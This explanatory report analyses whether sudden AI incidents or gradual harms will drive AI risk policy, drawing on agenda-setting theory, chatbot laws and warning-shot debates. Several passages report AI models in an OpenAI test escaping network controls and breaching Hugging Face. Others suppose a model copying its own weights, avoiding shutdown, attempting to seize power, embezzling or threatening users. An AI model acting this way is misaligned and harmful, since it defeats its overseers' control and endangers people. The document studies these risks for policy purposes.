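# Whether sudden incidents or gradual accumulation will drive AI risk policy

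## What the question asks, and how problems reach governments

AI risk policy consists of the laws, regulations and official guidance that governments use to try to limit actual and potential harm from artificial intelligence. These harms range from a chatbot endangering a child to a system escaping its developer's control. People who want stronger rules disagree about what will lead governments to adopt them. Many plan around a "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt action against a larger risk. Others expect policy to build up through many small harms and steady pressure. Still others fear that governments will fail to make use of a shock, or that it will come too late.

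Each route has an example from 2026. In July, AI models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and called the incident a "warning shot" a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or shut down. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

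Small harms had also been accumulating. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, programs that simulate a continuing human relationship. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists three as in force and nine as due to take effect in 2027. In October, New York, one of the twelve, went further and enacted a law that forbids a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour toward children and lets the state's attorney general sue developers who break it (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

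We can't conclude that slow harm is more likely to produce law just because twelve states have chatbot laws while the Kill Switch Act is still in committee. The Act has to get through Congress, which Levy describes as doing little to regulate AI, while the chatbot laws only had to get through state legislatures. The chatbot harms also weren't all slow. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, follow 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and note that high-profile incidents often prompted them.

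### Sudden harm and sudden law

How harm arrives is separate from how policy changes. Harm can come as a discrete incident, which is an event that people can date and identify as one thing. It can also come through gradual accumulation, as many small harms, findings or complaints build up, none of them decisive alone. Policy can change in a burst or in steps, which makes four combinations. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a study of how the US Congress responds to crises, provides material for all four.

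A familiar pattern is sudden harm followed by a burst of lawmaking. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress, after years of deadlock, passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Gradual harm can also be met with small policy steps. The H5N1 strain of avian influenza never infected more than 120 people a year, and over several years American policymakers revisited how they organise for health emergencies and who bears liability for vaccines.

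Sudden harm can lead to slow policy change. Research by Kristin O'Donovan, which DeLeo and colleagues draw on, found that a single disaster tends not to lead to reform, and that policy changes as experience of several disasters accumulates. COVID-19 was closer to a gradual problem that got a fast response. "Gradual" is a loose fit, since infections multiplied within weeks, but no single day marked the pandemic's arrival for Americans, and Congress still enacted eleven laws on it between early March and mid-August 2020.

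Slow pressure can also produce a burst of lawmaking, so a burst is not by itself evidence of a shock. Political scientists use the term punctuated equilibrium for long periods of little change followed by abrupt change. Policy may also not change at all, an outcome that none of the four combinations covers. School shootings in the United States repeatedly seize attention, and often no change in policy follows.

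The two forms of harm also overlap. DeLeo and colleagues argue that statistics and events lie on a continuum. During the pandemic, the public seemed to respond more to round numbers, such as 100,000 deaths, than to individual cases, so the rising count itself created events. Chatbot harms may work similarly, with a few notorious incidents coming to represent many complaints made over time.

### Three streams and a window

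The standard account of how problems get governments' attention comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations from 1972. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways, so a solution may exist before there is a problem to apply it to.

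Kingdon divided the process of setting a government's agenda into three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. Policymakers learn about these conditions through indicators (statistics that show a condition changing), feedback on existing programmes, and crises. The policy stream holds the proposals that officials, experts and interest groups have worked out and want adopted. The politics stream consists of which party holds power, what organised interests want, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

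Each stream moves at its own pace. When all three meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. The window lasts about as long as the public and the press are paying attention, which rarely leaves time to design a proposal from scratch, so somebody usually needs to have one ready. Kingdon gave a large role to the policy entrepreneur, a person or group that works to get a particular proposal adopted and joins the streams when a window opens.

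Lieu fits that description. The breach altered the problem stream within days. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, his bill already had coverage thresholds, a 15-day reporting deadline and daily fines, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody had worked on the idea earlier. The politics took longer to shift. In November, House Democrats, who will run the chamber from January, elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, and he began pressing for passage in the lame-duck session, the last weeks of the old Congress. If the bill passes then, the breach will have been one of at least three things that had to coincide.

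### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the phrase "focusing event" loosely for a disaster, a symbol that caught on, or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gave the idea a five-part definition narrow enough to make it measurable.

- The event is sudden. A plane crash is. COVID-19 was not, because American officials had weeks of notice between the first reports from China and the spread of the disease at home.
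- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The second half matters a good deal for AI. It lets in a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, and it lets in the Hugging Face breach, which alarmed people mainly because of what a more capable system might do next.
- The actual or possible harm falls on a definable place or "community of interest". An oil spill has a coastline. AI failures seldom have one, though children who talk to chatbots make up a recognisable community.
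- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. COVID-19 fails here too: US health agencies were acting on the virus in the first week of January 2020, and heavy press coverage began only in February and March.

That last condition is hard for AI incidents to meet, because companies run the most capable systems and see their failures first. An alarming result that stays inside a laboratory is not a focusing event. In the July case, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI identified the model five days later.

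Birkland used the term *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which events will focus attention, and many disasters with all five features don't. The term describes the event itself, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether it raised attention and whether that attention led to a law.

### Four meanings of "driven by"

The claim that a disaster "drove" a law can mean at least four things. The disaster may have put the issue on the agenda, the short list of problems that policymakers are seriously considering. It may have set the timing, by moving a stalled proposal through the legislature. It may have shaped the content, so that the law addresses what went wrong. Or it may have determined how strict the law is, meaning how heavy its penalties are, how many firms it covers, and how few exceptions it allows.

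The Exxon Valdez spill is a strong example of a sudden incident affecting when a law passes. According to the publisher's account of Birkland's book, the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The spill could therefore have prompted the Oil Pollution Act even though the Act was years in the making.

The July breach likewise seems to have affected some aspects of the Kill Switch Act more than others. It did not put advanced AI on the congressional agenda, since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a draft law on the subject in June, but it very probably determined when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. The bill's content has surprisingly little connection to the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberate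 attack by testers), and that it covers systems offered to outside customers. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced seems not to cover the kind of event that prompted it. Its fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, are severe, but there is no evidence of how strict a bill Lieu would have proposed without the breach.

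### Six questions to ask of any rule

To compare cases as different as an oil spill and a chatbot law, this report relies mainly on six questions that it asks about each one.

1. What triggered the rule? Sponsors will usually name something, and they have a reason to name whatever is most vivid, so the dates need checking.
2. How long was the lag between the event, or the first solid evidence of a slow harm, and the rule that answers it? After a spill the clock starts on a known day. For a slow harm reasonable people will pick different years, and this makes any comparison of the two lags rougher than it looks.
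3. What instrument did the government use? It might be a statute, an agency regulation, an executive order or a lawsuit. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did so under consumer protection laws they already had.
4. Was it a binding rule, a legal duty with a penalty, or a voluntary commitment or guidance? New statutes can be soft as well. Many laws that follow disasters, DeLeo and colleagues note, mostly send extra money to existing programmes.
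5. Did the proposal exist beforehand? If it did, the event probably mattered more for timing than for content.
6. Did it last? The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem fades once people see what solving it would cost. A rule can fade with it, through repeal, weak enforcement or a shrinking budget. Most of the state chatbot laws have yet to take effect, so for them the question is still open.

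### Would the rule have come anyway?

None of the six answers settles what would have happened without the event. An earlier proposal can be evidence either way. Congress had worked on oil-spill legislation for fourteen years without passing it, which suggests that it would have stayed stuck if the Exxon Valdez had missed the reef. But after that much work, the next spill or a change of leadership might also have been enough to get it passed. Kingdon found that symbols and policymakers' personal experiences mostly reinforce concerns that people already hold, according to a student summary by Mowl (2005), *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*. If larger events work partly like that too, some of the credit they get belongs to the existing concern.

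Several possible causes of a policy change also tend to occur around the same time, so timing alone is weak evidence for any one of them. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted state AI rules for three years, meaning that federal law would have overridden them. The bill they later introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would still bar states from placing some new duties on AI developers. House bills are numbered in order of introduction, and this one came eight places after the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Timing alone would suggest that the July breach led to both bills, but for the FRONTIER Act the June draft shows that to be at least half wrong. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. This was a real move toward strictness, but it followed not only the breach but also an election that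 gave her party the House and another season of state lawmaking.

People also remember the disasters that came before famous laws and forget the rest, which biases the evidence. Comparing events that had different results helps a little. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was as sudden as the Exxon Valdez spill, yet it had less concrete results, which the publisher's account of Birkland's book links to intangible damage and an already polarised debate. But the two events differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Dated drafts, earlier failed votes and the record of places that had no disaster are better evidence. They can often show that an event made a law pass sooner, but rarely that no law would have passed without it. With gradual accumulation, even the effect on timing is hard to show, because the harm has no clear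 starting date before which to look for a draft.

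## The case that a shock will move governments

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about advanced AI, says the head of a leading AI company told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster". In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell says the executive's reason was that this "would get governments to regulate". Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports the same remark and explains why companies don't stop on their own. If a company held back its next system until it had solved the problem of control, its investors would fire the chief executive, and the company would then go out of business. Only governments could stop every company at once, and this executive didn't expect them to try before a disaster.

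The remark is secondhand, and the person who made it presumably knows more about AI than about legislatures. But policy researchers and campaigners have made the same case in more detail.

### Why warnings alone don't move legislators

The case begins with how few politicians have taken in the warnings. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay, the head of the French think tank CeSIA counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every area) or loss of control over AI. The essay also cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, which are close to the most effective form of persuasion known, shifted people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities,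 probably achieves very little.

These figures support waiting less than they seem to. The number of members speaking up was doubling about every five and a half months without a disaster, and CeSIA's head uses the figures to argue for more lobbying now.

A legislator who is privately convinced that AI is dangerous may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained this in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) with a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. The students in company were trying to look calm while checking whether anyone else was worried.

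A fire alarm solves this problem even though, as Yudkowsky points out, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. It creates common knowledge, in that everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. A vivid AI disaster might do the same for a legislature. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would ever provide such an alarm, and he wrote the essay to persuade people to start work without one. Those who count on a shock accept his account of how alarms work but expect one to come. The experiment is also of limited use here because the students had nothing to gain by staying in the smoke, whereas some opponents of AI regulation have a great deal to lose if it passes.

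### How a crisis might break a deadlock

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, addresses those opposing interests. The United States would rather shield its AI industry than bind it by treaty. China can't accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Countries without leading AI companies care more about getting the technology than about restraining it. Regulators are also badly outspent. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which the paper says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

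Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could change this, but better-designed summits won't. A crisis would shorten the time for decisions, weaken those who normally block agreement, and give some officials and experts temporary authority to act. Their examples include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, after which governments agreed to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

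The paper shows that a crisis can break a deadlock, but not how often this happens, because its three main case studies were chosen to illustrate different kinds of response. These are the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. The paper also concedes that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", though they have frequently produced governance of some kind.

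Governments' response to an AI disaster may depend as much on whether there is someone to blame as on how urgent the problem seems. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer lc, argues that people would blame a company for an AI disaster, whereas they treat a virus as a natural event. For this reason, lc disagreed with observers who expect an AI disaster to go the way of COVID-19, which killed millions of people without producing a serious effort to prevent the next pandemic. The essay's model is Three Mile Island, which didn't conclusively kill anyone but, in lc's account, led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. If the press could blame a big technology company for millions of deaths, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research, along with a good deal of counterproductive policy.

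That account overstates the effect of Three Mile Island. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research group's catalogue of past cases, safety rules were already tightening before the accident and the industry had cancelled many planned plants. A commenter on lc's post raised another difficulty. Suppose a nuclear warhead goes off in a city, and some experts blame an AI while others blame hackers or thieves. A year later the evidence points to an AI, but the disaster is no longer news. The argument from blame works only if people can identify the culprit while they are still paying attention.

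### What counts as a warning shot

*Warning shot*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, acknowledges that people often use "warning shot", "fire alarm" and "warning sign" interchangeably, though their stricter definitions differ a lot. The entry reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about future ones and so reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. A "warning sign" is any event that raises concern about such a risk, even a persuasive book.

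In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities preferred the term "risk awareness moment", which doesn't presume an event. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), he described it as a point after which concern is high enough to make extreme measures "possible, though not inevitable".

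| Term | Must there be harm? | Must minds change? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (EA Forum) | Yes, a global catastrophe | Yes, enough to reduce existential risk |
| Warning shot (Kokotajlo) | No | Yes, more than half of relevant sceptics |
| Fire alarm (Yudkowsky) | No | Yes, and everyone must know that others have noticed |
| Warning sign (EA Forum) | No | Yes, but any rise in concern is enough |
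| Risk awareness moment (Guest) | No, nor a single event | Yes, enough to make extreme measures possible |

Which past events count as evidence depends on the definition used. Of the twelve entries in AI Impacts' catalogue, only COVID-19 did significant harm worldwide, so it is the only candidate under the strictest definition. The catalogue lists it under the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and reports no significant policy change on the kind of research that theory implicates. The evidence that shocks move governments looks much stronger if warning signs also count, because that adds Chernobyl and the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole, which was followed by a global treaty within two years.

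All five definitions also require the event to change somebody's mind, which makes "warning shots raise concern" true by definition. The looser sense, an event that *could* prompt action, is more useful because it includes events that governments ignore. OpenAI called July's Hugging Face breach a warning shot in roughly this sense. Calling it one in Kokotajlo's sense would require knowing what the sceptics thought before and after the breach.

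In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo accepted that a series of minor events that gradually convinced most sceptics would be just as good as a single large one, and that it was much more likely. By that standard, some of what people call waiting for a warning shot is waiting for gradual accumulation.

### The kinds of event people have in mind

Accidents are the most familiar kind of shock. Wilkinson and colleagues describe autonomous weapons that misidentify a target and start an international conflict, and failures that spread through an energy grid. In lc's scenario, a large company sells an AI agent, its customers install it in infrastructure or military equipment, and a group of these agents kills many people. A failed attempt by an AI to seize power would be more frightening, but Kokotajlo put the chance of seeing one at only about 5 per cent, because he thought an AI capable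 of scaring people that badly would usually be capable enough either to succeed or to wait. A commenter expected a run of smaller scandals, with AI "employees" embezzling money and assistants threatening their users.

Misuse would be different because a human attacker would take much of the blame. Wilkinson and colleagues list engineered pathogens, and coups that combine cyberattacks with faked messages from national leaders. An AI-assisted attack might also look like one carried out without AI until investigators finished their work.

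An alarming test result harms nobody, and it may not persuade people much. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock of what would change the minds of people who disagreed about AI risk. The best candidate was an evaluation that found an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. That is a large increase, but most people who put a danger at 1 per cent probably wouldn't demand that an industry stop.

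Developers could try to make test results more vivid through staged demonstrations. If a laboratory caught a model trying to escape, it could let the attempt continue against fake systems and record how far the model went. Officials would then see the model's actions and not just a score. But they would also know that the laboratory had set up the test, so doubters could easily dismiss it as artificial.

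The last type of shock is sudden economic disruption. AI trading systems might freeze financial markets, or the main AI providers might fail together and take down banks, hospitals and food distribution. Job losses fit this type less well because they could be gradual. Anton Leicht, a critic of the view that a shock will move governments, suggests in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that they could come a few positions at a time and never make headlines.

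A disclosure can also turn a slow harm into a shock. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades. The public learned of it in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. According to AI Impacts, another research scandal, at Willowbrook, also contributed to the act.

### Why officials and AI researchers may be alarmed by different things

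Suppose a laboratory catches a model copying its own weights to another server. AI researchers would see that such a model could run many copies of itself and become very hard to switch off, and that this one had apparently tried to. A defence official without that background might see only a strange software problem that the company had noticed and fixed. But the same official would need no briefing to be alarmed by an AI that designed a new weapon of mass destruction, broke into critical infrastructure or gave a rival's army a sudden advantage.

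How officials understand the danger shapes the remedy they choose. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model notable for its hacking ability, the head of CeSIA found that the news helped in meetings with ministers' staff when the subject was cybersecurity, but did little for the discussion of other risks. One person's meetings are thin evidence, but this is what we would expect if officials respond to the threat they already recognise.

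Sputnik is a more worrying precedent. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* presents the Soviet satellite of 1957 as a model of a shock that worked. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. The satellite hurt nobody, and the US government still responded very fast, but it responded by racing the Soviet Union. An AI event that officials read as proof of a rival's strength could also lead them to race.

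If intelligence analysts tell security officials in advance which developments would signal a serious danger, the officials could take a later report of those developments seriously even without a dramatic public event. Someone would first have to persuade the analysts to include loss of control over AI among the dangers they watch for.

### Plans that assume a shock

A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* described a "wait for a crisis" strategy for Congress, which is to prepare legislation, talk to people about it, and have it ready when Congress wants to act. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends a milder version, drafting "blueprints for regulation that isn't politically tractable today" for use after a stunning new capability or a prominent failure, while also pursuing whatever progress is possible now.

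In a planning thread, *Plans for warning shots / wake-up calls*, some campaigners judged that a pause in AI development "would probably be a lot more feasible" after a warning shot. Before one happened, they wanted to know which policymakers to contact, have action plans with credible signatories, and be able to mobilise volunteers. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposed going further and negotiating agreements in advance that a named event would be the tipping point for action. This would make the event harder to explain away, but the parties would have to sign while the danger was still abstract, which is the difficulty the shock was supposed to remove.

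Wilkinson and colleagues have the most elaborate plan. They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties that name unacceptable risks, define the conditions that would trigger emergency powers, and give AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. They also recommend tools for shutting models down and diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotlines. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, has a narrower focus on how researchers and advocates should communicate so that they can influence policy when a crisis gives them the chance.

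*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to act later. This approach would suit a world in which a shock arrives, but steadily mounting evidence could also prompt the government to act, so the paper does not clearly support the view that a shock will be what moves governments.

Waiting for a shock is riskier than preparing for one. Drafting a treaty that nobody needs wastes some lawyers' time, while holding back a main proposal until after a disaster may lose a group years. Leicht complains of people who answer every doubt about political feasibility by promising that a wake-up call is coming, and Holly Elmore attacks the same habit in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. For those still waiting in late 2026, the moment may already have arrived. In September, OpenAI's head of global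 affairs declared the policy window open and called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### What should happen if the view is right

The weak version of this view is that shocks sometimes speed up policy, which almost no evidence could disprove. The strong version, that governments won't adopt serious rules without a shock, is easier to test and more likely to be wrong.

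If the view that shocks move governments is right, binding rules should cluster in the year or two after vivid events. Proposals that had been stuck for years should pass then, with votes from former opponents. Mounting evidence and patient lobbying should have achieved little beforehand. A run of strict AI laws without a preceding shock would count heavily against the strong version of this view, at least for the level of government that passed them. State laws can't refute the claim by Wilkinson and colleagues, because it is about international coordination.

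The kind of event should also matter. If lc is right about blame, sudden harm that people can quickly trace to a company should produce more law than equally serious harm for which no one is clearly responsible. Ben Norman's *When have warning shots led to international ...* adds conditions for international agreements, including harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned incentives, and ready solutions. He suspects that AI events may not readily meet them. An event that met them all and still led to nothing would be strong evidence against the view that shocks move governments.

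Finally, the response has to address more than the failure that prompted it. If governments respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by tightening network security and do nothing about the development of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), the shock will have led to action, but not to the policy most of these planners are waiting for.

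## The case that policy will build up gradually

Waiting for a shock works only if one arrives while governments can still act on it. People who expect gradual change doubt this for two independent reasons. They think AI may do its worst damage through many small disruptions, so that an alarming event comes too late or never comes. They also think governments make most law in small steps, often in response to ordinary cases, whatever form the harm takes.

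### Many small harms and a late trigger

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under her *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt, large-scale event. The stock example is a machine that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

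The accumulative path begins with many AI systems causing local problems. These spread through the links between markets, governments and armies, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. They also reinforce themselves, as when a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself, and past some threshold even a small shock can cause it to collapse.

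Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals break into home networks through smart refrigerators, fabricated video has made rational public debate almost impossible, and democracies spy on their citizens much as autocracies do. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

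Kasirzadeh's scenario only partly supports the idea that there will be no event to wait for. Before the final blackout, networks of hijacked devices have repeatedly attacked critical infrastructure, and small laboratories have used AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Politicians would notice these things, but each would probably look like a separate problem for a separate agency, and the event that revealed the connection would come after society had lost the ability to recover. The blackout is also a much larger trigger than the theory requires. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile enough society, but losing electricity across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one.

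She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She responds that today's world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. She would run both together and stop treating social harms such as manipulation as separate from existential risk. A government that waited for the trigger before building the network would be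 too late. The network would also have to recognise when disruptions were nearing a dangerous threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting those thresholds to later research.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions can't run without human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and it gives people the money to be consumers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. States funded by oil already tend to be less answerable to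 their citizens than states funded by taxes.

People could gradually lose control to AI without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, its citizens will have money, but they will rely on the government for it, and the government will no longer need them.

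In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might keep their wealth and even get richer. The economy would grow and crime might fall, so legislators could not point to a particular day when something had gone wrong. People would notice the severe version, in which they could no longer afford basic necessities, but by then they would have little power to respond.

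Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone could fall behind economically. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise says most of the work comes after AI systems are in use, in managing how they enter society and making sure people's needs are met. Much of AI risk policy would then look like labour and welfare policy.

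Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both treat society as passive, with feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička therefore expects conflict to interrupt the smooth trend, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives.

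If he is right, slow harm would lead to specific events, such as strikes and riots, that legislators could respond to. But he concedes that the machine-breakers he cites often had only a short-lived direct impact. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted policing to make protest less effective. Workers who organised early would have a better chance, because governments would still need their labour.

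### Why policy moves in small steps

The classic statement of the idea that policy builds up gradually is a 1959 essay on "muddling through" by Charles Lindblom of Yale University. Lindblom argued that agencies decide with limited information and limited analysis, according to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*. They start from the policy they already have, compare a few options that differ slightly from it, and adjust again once they see the results. This approach, known as incrementalism, differs from the textbook ideal, in which officials agree on their goals, examine every option and choose the best.

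Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) uses the US federal budget to explain why policy builds up gradually. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings, and no person or committee could compare every item with every other. Congress divided the work among subcommittees and passed a series of separate spending bills. Its members also disagreed about goals. One might want a tax cut for its own sake while another wanted it to increase employment, yet both could vote for it. Requiring them to agree on goals first could have prevented them from agreeing on the tax cut.

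Similar bargains are possible on AI. A legislator who worries about children using chatbots and one who worries about losing control of AI could both support a duty to report incidents. They wouldn't have to agree on which danger was greater, whereas a treaty that listed the unacceptable risks in advance would force them to argue about it.

Incrementalism may also explain why campaigners and officials frustrate each other. Travelwest's *incrementalism or muddling through* (2020), a summary of Lindblom's essay, notes that officials have an intimate knowledge of past decisions that outsiders lack, so both may talk intelligently and still find each other unsatisfactory. A ministry considering a small change to its product-safety rules may well react this way to a campaigner with a comprehensive plan for superintelligence.

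In *Incrementalism* (2015), Jonathan Bendor separates Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning from his case for small steps, and judges that the criticism has held up well. Hayes adds a constitutional reason for small steps in *The Limits of Policy Change*. Under checks and balances, politicians with different goals have to bargain and compromise.

These arguments explain why policy changes are small better than they explain why policy changes at all. Lindblom's main example is a budget, and Congress has to fund the government every year. Congress has no such deadline for an AI bill, and the checks and balances that weaken a proposal can also block it.

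### Law from ordinary cases

If a family sues a chatbot company, a court has to deal with the case even if no politician is thinking about AI. Its ruling may guide later cases, and a run of expensive settlements can show other companies what a similar failure might cost. Regulators and state attorneys general have more choice about which complaints to pursue, but they can often act under existing laws, as eight states did when they sued OpenAI in October.

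Insurers may also respond more readily to many small harms than to one shock. They struggle to price an enormous disaster because they have few past examples, while thousands of modest claims give them plenty of data. As claims rise, an insurer can charge more, demand precautions or refuse cover. None of these is a binding rule, but a company that can't get insurance may change its behaviour sooner than one facing a bill stuck in committee. However, refusing cover may leave injured people with nobody able to pay them.

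State legislatures can ignore a problem, just as Congress can, but there are fifty of them, they can copy one another's bills, and failure in one state doesn't stop the rest. By the time a shock arrives, states and courts may already have worked out who is liable and what companies must disclose, and Congress might do little more than extend those rules nationwide. In the strongest version of this argument, shocks can affect when Congress acts, but most of the law's content still comes from ordinary cases.

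Most of this activity depends on an injured person who can identify who did the harm, and gradual disempowerment rarely produces one. No court will hear a complaint, and no insurer will receive a claim, about humans making slightly fewer of the economy's decisions. Ordinary institutions could therefore produce AI law steadily while doing little about the slow harms that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

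### Do governments neglect slow harms?

The main objection to expecting steady progress is that governments tend to neglect harms that build up slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains why this might happen with AI. People can easily imagine and discuss a catastrophe, whereas the harm from repeated everyday use may never involve an event that clearly breaks a rule. In every reply, a chatbot could acknowledge a user's distress, offer a plausible interpretation and avoid prohibited content, yet the conversation as a whole could still do harm.

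Sometimes a slow danger grows without the small failures that would warn of it. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of banks that held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. The system kept absorbing shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point. She concludes that counting on an accident to prompt a ban makes more sense for decisive risks than for at least some accumulative ones. Those call for testing how well whole systems would withstand a shock. Central banks now run such stress tests, which are her best example of watching for a slow danger, but the tests became an important tool only after a shock, the financial crisis.

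The precautionary principle, which roughly tells governments to avoid choices that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm, may not help much either. Vredenburgh points out that its advice depends on how many choices a government considers together. One more AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so a cautious official would approve it. The same official might reject a hundred such systems as a group, but officials usually decide on them one at a time. Incrementalism has the same weakness, because it compares each step with the last one. Its great advantage is that people can correct small mistakes, but they lose that chance if the damage becomes irreversible before anyone sees it.

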